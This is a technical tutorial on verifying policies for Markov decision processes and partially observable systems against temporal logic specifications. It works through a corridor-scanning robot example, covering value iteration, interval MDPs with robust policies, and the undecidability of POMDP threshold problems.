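# Verifying robust policies for partially observable systems against temporal logic specifications

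## Markov models, hidden states and temporal logic

Probabilistic model checking is an automated way to work out how likely a system is to meet a requirement. An engineer builds a mathematical model of the system in which some steps happen by chance, and writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things unfold over time. A program then computes the probability that the model satisfies the requirement, or decides whether that probability is above a given threshold. Engineers have used the method on wireless protocols, computer security, task scheduling, and robots and other autonomous systems. PRISM and Storm are two of the most widely used programs for it.

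In many such systems, a controller must act on imperfect sensor readings. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in a large office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and a T-junction like an L-junction. A guarantee that relies on the robot's exact position is useless if the robot cannot determine it.

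A much simpler robot can illustrate the main ideas. It has to reach the far side of a building through either a left or a right corridor. An obstacle blocks exactly one of them, each with probability 1/2, and the robot crashes if it enters the blocked one. It may scan any number of times before entering. Each scan identifies the blocked corridor correctly with probability 0.85, but also has a 0.02 chance of ending the mission, for example because the battery dies. The set-up is close to the "tiger problem" of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them, and listening locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. The main difference is that listening incurs a small fixed penalty instead of a risk of ending the task.

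### Markov chains, decision processes and policies

A Markov chain consists of a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state. The next state depends only on the current one (the Markov property). A path is a sequence of states that the chain can pass through, and the probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

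A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. It has a set S of states with an initial state, a set A of actions, and a transition function P. For a state s and an action a available there, P(s,a) is a distribution over successor states, and P(s,a)(s′) is the probability of moving to s′. Labels such as "goal" and "crash" mark the states that requirements refer to. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. In one cell the robot can choose to go east or southeast, but the outcome depends on the environment. If it chooses east, it gets there with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

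A policy, also called a strategy or scheduler, is a rule for making these choices. Formally, it is a function from finite paths to probability distributions over the available actions, so it may use the whole history and may choose actions at random. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy never chooses at random. Fixing a policy removes every choice from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, called the induced chain, in which each event has a definite probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that the states of the induced chain are in general whole histories, of which there are infinitely many, but that for a memoryless policy they are simply the states of the MDP. This is convenient because no policy for an MDP reaches a target with higher probability than the best memoryless deterministic policy.

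If the robot could see the obstacle, its problem would be an MDP, and it could reach the goal with probability 1 by entering the open corridor without scanning.

### When the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose policy receives observations instead of states. Norman, Parker and Zou, in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems*, define it as an MDP together with a finite set O of observations and a function obs that assigns one observation to every state. States with the same observation must offer the same actions, since otherwise the available actions would distinguish them. A policy must also choose in the same way after any two paths with the same sequence of actions and observations. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) builds this condition in by defining a deterministic policy as a function from observation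 histories to actions. Many policies in practice are finite-state controllers, which use a fixed number of memory nodes instead of storing the full history.

In this definition the state determines the observation, but the definition can still model a noisy sensor. Kaelbling and colleagues use a more general definition, in which each action and resulting state gives a probability distribution over observations. Norman and colleagues note that any POMDP of this general kind has an equivalent, polynomially larger one in which the state determines the observation. The conversion makes the sensor reading part of the state and moves the noise into the transitions.

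In the robot example, while the robot is still choosing, the state records which corridor the obstacle blocks and what the latest scan reported (left, right, or nothing yet). Only the report is observable. Three more states represent the goal, a crash, and a mission ended by a scan. Each of these has its own observation, as does the initial state. From the initial state, the model moves to "left blocked" or "right blocked" with probability 1/2 each. The model has ten states and seven observations. The table gives the transitions for the three actions, with 0.833 = 0.98 × 0.85 and 0.147 = 0.98 × 0.15.

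| Action | Left corridor blocked | Right corridor blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Enter left | crash | goal |
| Enter right | goal | crash |
| Scan | report "left" 0.833, report "right" 0.147, mission over 0.02 | report "left" 0.147, report "right" 0.833, mission over 0.02 |

Without scanning, the robot can only guess, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.5. Randomising between the corridors does not help. The tutorial example in *Building POMDPs*, from the documentation of Stormvogel, a Python library for Storm, has the same structure. A coin lands out of the agent's sight, so the agent names the correct side half the time, whereas it could always do so if it saw the coin.

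Hiding the state does not always worsen performance so much. Norman and colleagues take up an old maze problem in which a robot starts at a random one of 11 locations and can see only the walls around it. It needs 4.3 moves on average to reach the target, compared with 3.9 if it can see the full state. Part of the difference arises because three locations have walls to the east and west and look identical to the robot. The best policy goes north from all three, because the view from there tells them apart, although a robot that knew it was in the middle one would go south towards the target. A POMDP has no separate category of action for gathering information, and moving north here changes both the robot's position and its knowledge.

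Hiding part of the state does not always lower the best achievable probability of success. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, model a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The best winning probability is about 0.631 whether or not the players can see how many pieces are left on the trees, since they can keep count. In a variant where someone steals fruit at random before the game starts, the players can no longer work out the number left by counting, and the best probability is 0.660 if they cannot see the trees and 0.666 if they can.

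Memory makes the difference in these cases. In a POMDP version of the grid world of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, two cells give the same observation. A robot that always goes south in those cells, or always goes east, has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. One that goes east twice and then south has a chance, because by then it has probably reached the cell where going south is the right move.

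### Belief

A policy that depends on the whole history would be awkward to work with because the history keeps growing. A single probability distribution, the belief b, can replace it. The belief assigns to each state s the probability b(s) that the system is in s, given all the actions and observations so far. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the belief as a sufficient statistic, meaning that once it is known, the history gives no further information about the current state.

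After an action a and an observation o, the new belief follows from Bayes' rule. For states s′ with obs(s′) = o,

$$b^{a,o}(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} P(s,a)(s')\, b(s)}{\sum_{s} b(s) \sum_{s'' :\, obs(s'')=o} P(s,a)(s'')}$$

and for all other states the new belief is 0. The numerator is the probability of landing in s′, averaged over the states in which the system might have been. The denominator is the total probability of receiving o, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to 1.

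Suppose the robot scans and the report is "left". The belief that the obstacle is on the left starts at 0.5. The probability that the obstacle is on the left and the report is "left" is 0.5 × 0.833 = 0.4165, and the probability that it is on the right and the report is "left" is 0.5 × 0.147 = 0.0735. The new belief in "left blocked" is therefore 0.4165 / (0.4165 + 0.0735) = 0.85. If a second scan also gives "left", the two terms are 0.85 × 0.833 = 0.70805 and 0.15 × 0.147 = 0.02205, and the belief rises to 0.70805 / 0.7301, or about 0.970. A third "left" raises it to about 0.995, though no number of reports brings it to 1. If the second report had been "right" instead, the belief would have returned to 0.5. The 0.98 chance of surviving a scan is a factor in every term and cancels out, because the risk is the same wherever the obstacle is.

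A robot that stored only the most likely state could not tell whether another scan was worth the risk. The most likely state has the obstacle on the same side after one report as after two agreeing reports, but the chance of crashing on entry is 0.15 after one and 0.03 after two.

The hidden part of the robot's state never changes, so only the reports change its belief. In general, a belief also changes when the system's state does, and failing to observe something counts as evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, of which the third is the goal and the only one that looks different. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. An agent starts with belief 1/3 in each non-goal cell, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief is then 0.1 in the first cell and 0.45 in each of the second and fourth.

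### Four temporal formulas

Temporal logic describes paths. Its basic ingredients are the labels on states, the usual "not" (¬) and "and" (∧), and a few temporal operators, which combine into the four patterns that cover most requirements on a robot:

- **F goal** ("eventually goal", reach): some state on the path carries the label goal.
- **G ¬crash** ("always not crash", avoid): no state on the path carries the label crash.
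- **¬crash U goal** ("not crash until goal", avoid until reach): the path gets to a goal state, and no state before it is a crash.
- **G F dock** ("always eventually dock"): the path visits a docking station infinitely often. This suits a patrol robot that must keep returning to recharge.

The corridor robot can satisfy G ¬crash with probability 1 by scanning until the mission ends, without ever reaching the goal. The until formula, ¬crash U goal, excludes this because it requires the robot to reach the goal. PRISM also has a weak until, W, which drops that requirement, so scanning forever would satisfy ¬crash W goal. In this model a crash is final, so ¬crash U goal and F goal hold on the same paths. They can differ in models where a robot can drive through a hazard and continue. Each operator also has a version with a deadline, such as F≤10 goal for reaching the goal within ten steps.

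Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probabilities to CTL, an older logic whose formulas attach "on all paths" or "on some path" to every temporal operator. According to *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023), Hansson and Jonsson replaced these two phrases with a probability operator P, so that a requirement can concern, say, 99% of executions rather than all of them or at least one. In PCTL, each P applies to a single temporal operator, and the resulting formula is true or false in a state, so it can appear inside another formula. For example, P≥0.9 [F P≥0.99 [G ¬crash]] requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the system reaches a state from which it will never crash with probability at least 0.99. Norman and colleagues exclude such nesting from their logic for POMDPs because it makes finding a policy considerably harder.

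Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single path and lets temporal operators combine freely, without a P between them. For example, G F dock is an LTL formula, and so is G (request → F reply), which requires every request to be followed eventually by a reply. The formula F (a ∧ F b) requires a visit to a and then one to b. A policy for this formula may need memory even when it sees the state, because what to do next depends on whether the visit to a has already happened. Putting a single P around a whole LTL formula makes it a probabilistic requirement. For example, P≥1 [G F send], from PRISM's *The P operator*, requires a message to be sent infinitely often with probability 1. PRISM accepts PCTL and LTL properties for MDPs, but for POMDPs it supports only reachability, until and expected reward up to a target, according to PRISM's *Partially Observable Models*. The conditions in these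 properties must be observable, so if one state satisfies "goal", every state with the same observation must satisfy it too. This is why goal and crash have their own observations in the robot model.

The threshold in P≥0.85 lets a system meet a requirement even if it sometimes fails. No policy takes the corridor robot to its goal with certainty, because every scan may mislead it or end the mission, so a requirement that all paths satisfy ¬crash U goal would fail. The threshold instead requires the probability of satisfying the formula to be at least 0.85. This probability is calculated from the start and covers the whole run. It does not guarantee that a particular mission will succeed, and it does not distinguish between kinds of failure. A robot that crashes in 15% of its missions and one that loses 15% of them to dead batteries do equally well on P≥0.85 [¬crash U goal]. A designer who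 minds crashes more than dead batteries has to add a second formula, such as P≤0.05 [F crash].

### Three questions about one formula

The specification for the robot is P≥0.85 [¬crash U goal]. The formula does not specify which policies it applies to, and one can ask a model checker three different questions about it.

The verification problem, as Norman and colleagues define it, is to decide whether every policy satisfies the specification. A P formula with a bound has the same meaning in PRISM when the model is an MDP or a POMDP. The answer is yes exactly when the minimum probability of success over all policies is at least 0.85. For the robot the minimum is 0, because a policy that scans forever eventually fails the mission. The question is more useful when an adversary, such as an attacker on a security protocol, makes the choices. Hidden states then help the defender, because the attacker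 cannot base choices on secret data. An analysis that ignores this limit includes attacks that nobody could carry out.

To check whether a given policy satisfies the specification, the model checker needs only the induced Markov chain. Entering the left corridor at once satisfies it with probability 0.5, which is too low. Scanning once and then entering the corridor reported open narrowly fails, with probability 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833. The belief after the scan is exactly 0.85, but that figure applies only if the robot survives the scan, which has probability 0.98, and the specification also counts the missions that end during the scan.

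The synthesis problem is to decide whether any policy satisfies the specification, and a useful answer includes the policy itself. The answer depends on the maximum probability over all policies, which one can request by writing Pmax=? in place of a bound. A suitable policy exists if the maximum is above 0.85 and does not if it is below. If the maximum is exactly 0.85, there may be no suitable policy, because the maximum is strictly a supremum, which policies for a POMDP may approach without reaching. If the robot sees the obstacle, the maximum is 1. If it does not, each further scan can sharpen the belief but puts the mission at risk again, and finding the maximum means weighing these two effects over every possible sequence of reports.

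The policies of a POMDP are the policies of its underlying MDP that treat indistinguishable histories alike. Any property that holds for every policy of the MDP therefore also holds for every policy of the POMDP, and the maximum probability of satisfying a specification is never higher with hidden states than with visible ones. For synthesis, a check on the MDP can prove that a task is unachievable, but not that a robot with imperfect sensors can achieve it.

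The accuracy of all these answers depends on probabilities like 0.85 and 0.02, which are often estimated from data with statistical error. Optimal policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in transition probabilities, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024). Sensors also drift out of calibration or degrade after deployment, as Kraske, Ho and colleagues note in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026). A dependable guarantee therefore requires a robust policy, one that meets the specification for every model whose probabilities lie in a set of plausible values (an uncertainty set).

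## Model checking when the state is fully observed

When the state is fully observed, a model checker can compute the best achievable probability of satisfying the specification to any desired precision. Under one important assumption, it can also do this when engineers know the transition probabilities only within bounds. The methods for hidden states reuse most of these techniques.

The corridor robot fits this setting if it has a different scanner. Suppose that a scan has probability 0.833 of identifying the blocked corridor with certainty, 0.147 of returning no reading and 0.02 of ending the mission. Until a scan succeeds, the obstacle is equally likely to be on either side, so a single state, "unknown", describes the robot's situation. Entering a corridor from "unknown" leads to the goal or to a crash with probability 0.5 each. A successful scan leads to the state "known", where the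 robot can enter the open corridor. Adding goal, crash and mission over gives an MDP with five states.

### From a short program to a state space

Engineers usually write a short program that describes the model, for instance in PRISM's modelling language or in Python with Stormvogel, instead of listing the states by hand. The tool starts from the initial state, applies every available action, adds any new successor states, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more.

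Volk and colleagues do this for Orchard, the fruit-picking game from the previous section. Four trees carry four pieces of fruit each, and the raven starts five steps from the orchard. The die has one face for each type of fruit, a basket face that lets the player pick any fruit, and a raven face that moves the raven one step closer. A state records the fruit left on each tree, the raven's position and the latest throw. The resulting model has 22,469 states, compared with 90 for a small version with two trees, two pieces of fruit on each and a raven two steps away.

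This growth is the main practical limit on model checking, since each new variable multiplies the number of states. A decision diagram helps by storing the transitions in a compressed graph, which has 946 nodes for Orchard's 44,954 transitions. Bisimulation minimisation helps by merging states that behave identically, which shrinks the Orchard model by 95%.

### The Bellman equations

Write x(s) for the maximum probability of reaching the goal from state s. A search of the graph first finds the states where this probability is exactly 0 or 1. The search needs to know only which transitions are possible, so rounding errors cannot affect it. For the robot, x is 1 in "goal" and "known" and 0 in "crash" and "mission over". Every remaining state satisfies a Bellman equation:

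$$x(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\, x(s')$$

The value of an action is the average value of its successors, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. In the robot example, the only value left to find is u = x(unknown), which satisfies u = max(0.5, 0.833 + 0.147u). Scanning is the better action, so u = 0.833/0.853, or about 0.977.

The equations can have several solutions, and the smallest one gives the maximum probabilities. Suppose the robot could also wait in "unknown" at no risk. The equation would become u = max(0.5, 0.833 + 0.147u, u). Every number from 0.977 to 1 solves it, but 0.977 is the highest probability that any policy achieves.

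Value iteration is the usual way to solve the equations. It sets every undecided value to 0 and then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equations. After n rounds, a state's value is the maximum probability of reaching, within n steps, a state whose value the graph search set to 1. For the robot, the values are 0.833, 0.955, 0.973, 0.976 and so on, approaching 0.977.

Value iteration has two well-known alternatives. Policy iteration evaluates one policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until nothing improves. Linear programming minimises the sum of x(s) over all states s, subject to x(s) being at least the value of every action in s. It is the only one of the three with a polynomial-time guarantee. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports that policy iteration and value iteration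 generally need exponential time in the worst case. Yet after testing all three methods on three benchmark sets, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend value iteration, or its "optimistic" variant, as a sensible default. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that linear programming often falls behind once a model has more than a few thousand states.

The size of a model is a poor guide to how long value iteration takes. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, timed it on standard benchmarks. A network protocol with 1.87 million states took 345 iterations and 17 seconds. A consensus protocol with 166,016 states took 70,681 iterations and 369 seconds, because its processes can keep flipping coins for a very long time before they agree.

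### Knowing when to stop

Value iteration approaches the exact answer from below but generally never reaches it, so a program needs a stopping rule. Traditionally, it stops when no value changes by more than a threshold ε in a round, but the result can still be off by more than ε. In a four-state example by Forejt and colleagues with ε = 0.001, the iteration stops 0.00151 below the exact answer of 0.75.

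Much worse cases are easy to construct. Suppose a machine succeeds with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step, fails with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays as it is. It eventually succeeds with probability 1/2. But the first round of value iteration raises its value from 0 to only 10⁻⁷, so with a stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶ the iteration ends there and returns a probability of nearly 0. Until about a decade ago, popular model checkers used value iteration with no sound stopping rule. Underestimating a probability is harmless when checking that a system reaches a goal often enough, but dangerous when checking that it rarely crashes.

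Sound variants also bound the answer from above. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, list three that Storm implements:

- **Interval iteration** runs a second sequence that starts from 1. For the robot this gives 0.980, 0.9771 and 0.9766, while the lower sequence gives 0.833, 0.955 and 0.9735. After three rounds the true value must lie between 0.9735 and 0.9766. If the robot could wait in "unknown", the upper sequence would stay at 1 forever, so the algorithm has to merge such loops into single states beforehand.
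- **Sound value iteration** also computes the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), a second instance of value iteration supplies this number. For the robot it is 0.147³, or about 0.003, after three scans, and the lower value cannot be further than that from the truth.
- **Optimistic value iteration** guesses an upper bound slightly above the current value and tests it. If one application of the Bellman equations does not raise the guess in any state, it is a valid bound. A guess of 0.978 for the robot gives 0.833 + 0.147 × 0.978 = 0.9768, which is lower, so the guess stands. A guess of 0.976 gives 0.9765, which is higher, so the test rejects it.

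The extra running time is small. On Orchard, Volk and colleagues measured 0.015 seconds for ordinary value iteration, 0.018 for the optimistic variant and 0.24 for policy iteration. The three results differ by less than 4 × 10⁻⁷, and all round to a maximum winning probability of 0.6314. When they loosened the precision from the default of 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815.

Even the sound variants use floating-point numbers, which cannot represent a probability such as 1/10 exactly. Users who need to exclude rounding errors can switch Storm to exact fractions, which is slower.

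### Getting the policy out

Once the values are known, choosing an action with the highest value in each state gives a memoryless policy, but the choice between tied actions can matter. If the robot can wait in "unknown", waiting has the same value as scanning, 0.977, because the robot can still scan afterwards. However, a memoryless policy that chooses to wait there never reaches the goal. The algorithm of Forejt and colleagues avoids this by recording a new action for a state only when it strictly improves the value.

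The result is a table with one action per state, which for Orchard is too long for a person to check. Volk and colleagues searched for a small decision tree that could replace it. Storm's policy needed a tree 15 layers deep, partly because Storm had broken ties arbitrarily. When they allowed a test for which type of fruit had the most pieces left, they found a small tree in under a minute. Its rule is to use the basket on whichever type has the most fruit remaining.

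Fixing the policy also lets the user check it against other requirements. In Orchard, the policy that is best for winning has a 0.773 probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives, compared with 0.912 for a policy optimized only for this.

### Temporal logic beyond reachability

The other formulas reduce to the same computation. To handle ¬crash U goal, the algorithm gives crash states the value 0 and proceeds as before. For a nested PCTL formula, it first finds the states that satisfy the inner formula, then treats them as if they carried a label.

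LTL formulas may require a policy with memory, so the tool first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a finite-state machine that changes state as it reads the labels along a path. For F (a ∧ F b), the automaton has three states: "a not yet seen", "a seen, waiting for b" and "done". The tool then builds the product of the MDP and the automaton, in which each state pairs an MDP state with an automaton state and each move updates both. Maximising the probability of F (a ∧ F b) in the MDP is the same as maximising the probability of reaching "done" in the product. A memoryless policy for the product is a policy for the original MDP that uses the automaton's state as its memory.

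For formulas about infinite behaviour, PRISM uses a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs (F, G) of state sets. The automaton accepts a path if, for at least one pair, the run visits F infinitely often and G only finitely often. The formula G F dock needs only two automaton states, "just saw dock" and "did not". Its single pair has F containing only "just saw dock" and G empty, so the automaton accepts exactly the paths that see dock infinitely often.

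An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, within which a policy can stay forever and move from any state to any other. Under any policy, a run almost surely ends up staying in some end component. An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains a state from F and none from G. Once inside an accepting end component, a policy can keep visiting all of its states and so satisfy the formula with probability 1. The maximum probability of satisfying an LTL formula is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component (*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2018), and value iteration can compute it.

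Suppose the far side of the robot's building has a workshop and a docking station with a safe path between them, and the requirement is G F dock. The workshop and the dock form an accepting end component. The "mission over" state, where the robot stays put forever, is a non-accepting end component. "Unknown" is not part of any end component, because every scan may take the robot out of it for good. The maximum probability of satisfying G F dock is therefore the probability of reaching the far side, 0.977.

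The main difficulty in model checking an MDP against an LTL formula is the size of the automaton. For a formula of length n, the construction in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a Rabin automaton with up to 2^(2^O(n)) states. However, the running time is only polynomial in the size of the MDP, and most requirements that engineers write are short.

### Probabilities known only within bounds

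The numbers 0.833, 0.147 and 0.02 would in practice come from trials of the scanner. An interval MDP replaces each of them with a range. For every transition it has a lower bound P̌(s,a,s′) and an upper bound P̂(s,a,s′), and the uncertainty set of a state and action contains every distribution that respects them:

$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \Big\{ \mu \;:\; \check P(s,a,s') \le \mu(s') \le \hat P(s,a,s') \text{ for all } s', \;\; \sum_{s'} \mu(s') = 1 \Big\}$$

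In PRISM's language, the user can write an interval such as [0.8,0.9] in place of a probability. Interval MDPs are also used as finite approximations of systems with continuous states. In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), for example, the intervals represent parts of the dynamics that the finite model leaves out.

To find a robust policy, it is usual to imagine an opponent, nature, who picks the worst distribution from each set after seeing the robot's action. The Bellman equation gains an inner minimum:

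$$x(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \; \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, x(s')$$

Robust value iteration applies this equation repeatedly, as before, and solves the inner minimum afresh in each round. When the transition probabilities are given as intervals, a simple procedure described by Suilen and colleagues finds this minimum. It sorts the successors from worst to best by their current value and gives each one its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability to the worst successor, up to its upper bound, before moving on to the next.

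Suppose the trials support the intervals in the table for the robot's scan. The lower bounds add up to 0.84, which leaves 0.16 to distribute.

| Result of scan | Value | Interval | Lower bound | Added by nature | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission over | 0 | [0.01, 0.05] | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| No reading | u | [0.08, 0.22] | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Blocked corridor identified | 1 | [0.75, 0.90] | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

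"Mission over" receives 0.04, which brings it to its upper bound. "No reading" receives the remaining 0.12 and stays below its upper bound, while a successful scan stays at its lower bound. No other choice is worse for the robot, because moving probability from a better outcome to a worse one would break a bound. The equation becomes u = max(0.5, 0.75 + 0.20u), whose solution is u = 0.75/0.80 = 0.9375. Scanning until the sensor identifies the blocked corridor therefore reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9375 for every scanner within the bounds, comfortably above the required 0.85.

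Uncertainty can also change which policy is best. Suppose the robot can instead call an operator, who steers it to the goal with probability exactly 0.95. With the point estimates, scanning is better (0.977). With the intervals, calling the operator is better, because scanning guarantees only 0.9375. PRISM's tutorial *Autonomous drone* has a larger example of the same effect. A drone can fly close to some obstacles or detour through an area where the wind is less well understood. Past a certain level of uncertainty about the wind, the more direct route becomes better.

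### Worst-case and best-case queries

A query on an interval MDP has to specify the policy's objective and nature's objective, and PRISM's *Uncertain Models* lists them in that order. Pmaxmin=? [F goal] returns the highest probability of reaching the goal that a policy can guarantee when nature picks the worst probabilities, which is 0.9375 for the robot. In Pmaxmax=? [F goal], nature also maximises the probability. The procedure is the same except that the successors are sorted from best to worst, which gives scan probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and a value of 0.90/0.91, or 0.989.

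Only Pmaxmin gives a guarantee for a controller. If Pmaxmax falls below the threshold, no policy can meet the requirement for any probabilities in the set. Pmaxmax is also the right query when an attacker chooses the policy and the formula describes a break-in, since the defender needs an upper limit that holds for every policy and all probabilities in the set. Pminmin checks whether all policies reach the goal often enough under all probabilities.

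Volk and colleagues ran the worst-case and best-case analyses on Orchard. They replaced the 1/6 probability of each die face with the interval [5/36, 7/36]. The maximum winning probability was 0.6314 with the exact die, 0.4315 in the worst case and 0.7961 in the best case. They observe that changing the die probabilities by up to 1/36 matters far more than how the players use the basket.

In the inner step, nature distributes the probability left over after the six lower bounds, which add up to 30/36. The remaining 6/36 is enough to raise exactly three faces to 7/36, and nature always raises the raven. Once a tree is empty, its face is also a good one to raise, because throwing it wastes a turn. The worst die therefore changes with the position in the game.

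Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013) found similar sensitivity in a consensus protocol, in which several processes flip coins until they agree on a value. In *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, they let one process use a biased coin. With fair coins, increasing a parameter R of the protocol raises the minimum probability of agreement on a given value towards 0.5. With a bias of up to 1%, this probability soon starts to fall as R grows, and with a bias of up to 15% it quickly drops to 0. Tuning R on the exact model would therefore make the protocol more vulnerable.

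### Why the problem stays tractable

This works because nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. This property is called (s,a)-rectangularity, and interval MDPs have it by definition. The algorithm can therefore replace one minimisation over complete models with a small separate minimisation for each state and action. For intervals, each of these requires little more than a sort.

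Rectangularity also means that an optimal robust policy for reachability can be memoryless and deterministic. It further ensures that, for formulas without a deadline, it makes no difference whether nature must fix its probabilities once or may change them on every visit to a state. With a deadline, the results can differ because the worst distribution may depend on how many steps remain. The worst case is one particular MDP in the set, so the players of Orchard could not do better than 0.4315 against it even if they knew how it loads the die in each position.

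Puggelli and colleagues proved that checking a PCTL formula without deadlines takes polynomial time for interval MDPs and several other convex uncertainty sets. For intervals, their algorithm reduces the problem to one linear program. The result concerns verification over all policies and all probabilities, where the policy and nature both maximise or both minimise the same probability. When a controller maximises and nature minimises, the corresponding program is no longer convex, as Suilen and colleagues explain, so tools rely on robust value iteration or policy iteration. This setting is a stochastic game between the controller and nature, and *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses that connection to give algorithms with sound stopping rules.

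Most of these methods also assume that every model in the set allows the same transitions, so an interval can include 0 only if it is [0, 0]. Otherwise nature could delete a transition, and the graph search that finds the states with probability 0 or 1 would no longer be valid for the whole set. The end components could also differ between models, so the condition matters for LTL on interval MDPs too, which PRISM supports. In PRISM's drone model, every lower bound is at least 0.0001.

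Rectangularity can make a guarantee weaker than necessary when one unknown quantity affects several states. Suppose a robot must pass two doors, the first open with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The robot gets through with probability at least 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An interval MDP ignores the link between the doors and allows both probabilities to be 0.1, so it gives a lower bound of 0.01, which is valid but loose. The Orchard result is loose for the same reason, since a real die has a fixed bias that does not depend on the state of the trees. PRISM loosens the bound further when two modules of a model move together, because it multiplies their intervals as if they were independent.

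Keeping such links in the model makes the problem much harder. Suilen and colleagues report that, for discounted rewards, evaluating even a fixed policy is NP-hard once the uncertainty set is not rectangular, and that the best policy may need both memory and randomisation.

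## What can be decided when the state is hidden

When the state is visible, a model checker can approximate the best probability of reaching a target to any desired precision, and some memoryless policy achieves it. No algorithm can approximate this probability for every POMDP, and in some POMDPs no policy achieves it. Algorithms exist for some narrower questions, mostly about probability exactly 1, and for some restricted classes of model, one of which contains the corridor robot.

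### Why memory can grow without bound

Suppose scans no longer carry the 0.02 risk of ending the mission. The robot's belief then depends only on the lead, meaning how many more reports have named one corridor than the other. One natural policy scans until the lead reaches a fixed d and then enters the corridor named less often. The lead reaches any d with probability 1, and the policy succeeds with probability 0.85^d / (0.85^d + 0.15^d).

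| Lead required | Probability of reaching the goal | Average number of scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 7.1 |

The supremum is 1, but no policy attains it. A policy must enter a corridor to reach the goal, and it does so after finitely many reports, when the belief is still below 1, so it may crash. There are only finitely many deterministic controllers with a given number of memory nodes, and each falls short of 1, so getting closer to 1 takes more and more memory.

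Some tasks require infinite memory. Suppose that after every attempt the obstacle moves to a random corridor and the robot starts again. The robot must reach the goal infinitely often and crash only finitely often, which in LTL is G F goal ∧ F G ¬crash. A policy that always waits for a lead of 3 crashes in about 0.55% of its attempts, and so infinitely often. Any other finite-memory policy that keeps making attempts also crashes infinitely often, because its chance of crashing on each attempt does not approach zero. But if a policy waits for a lead of n on the nth attempt, its expected number of crashes over the whole run is 0.15 + 0.030 + 0.0055 + …, or about 0.19. It therefore crashes finitely often with probability 1, but it must store n, which grows without bound.

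### Why no algorithm answers the threshold question

The threshold question is whether some policy reaches the target with probability at least p. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved questions of this kind undecidable, meaning that no program answers them correctly for every POMDP. They adapted an older result about probabilistic finite automata, which are in effect POMDPs with a single observation. Because the observation never changes, a deterministic policy for such a model is a fixed sequence of actions.

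Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, presents a short proof that goes back to Nasu and Honda in 1969. It starts from Post's Correspondence Problem. The input is a list of pairs of binary words, and the task is to find a sequence of pairs whose first words, joined together, spell the same string as their second words. No algorithm solves this for every list, because a list can encode the run of an arbitrary computer program. The proof turns a list into a POMDP in three steps:

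1. **Two hidden states turn a word into a probability.** The system starts in state 0. Reading a 1 moves it from state 0 to state 1 with probability 1/2, and reading a 0 moves it back with probability 1/2. If x is the probability of being in state 1, it becomes (1 + x)/2 after a 1 and x/2 after a 0. Reading 1, 1, 1 therefore gives 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, which are the binary fractions 0.1, 0.11 and 0.111.
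2. **Each action adds one pair of words.** One copy of this device reads the first words and ends in state 1 with probability φ. Another copy reads the second words and gives ψ. After a small change to the words, so that zeros at the end of a fraction count, a sequence solves the puzzle exactly when φ = ψ.
3. **A final "stop" action compares the two.** At the start, the system secretly picks one of three modes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In these modes, stopping leads to the target with probability φψ, 1 − φ² and 1 − ψ² respectively. The total is

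$$\tfrac12\varphi\psi + \tfrac14(1-\varphi^2) + \tfrac14(1-\psi^2) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac14(\varphi-\psi)^2$$

The probability of reaching the target is 1/2 only if φ = ψ, so some policy achieves at least 1/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. For example, with the pairs (1, 11) and (11, 1), using the first pair alone gives φ = 1/2 and ψ = 3/4, so the probability is 0.484. Using both pairs spells 111 on each side, and the probability is 0.5.

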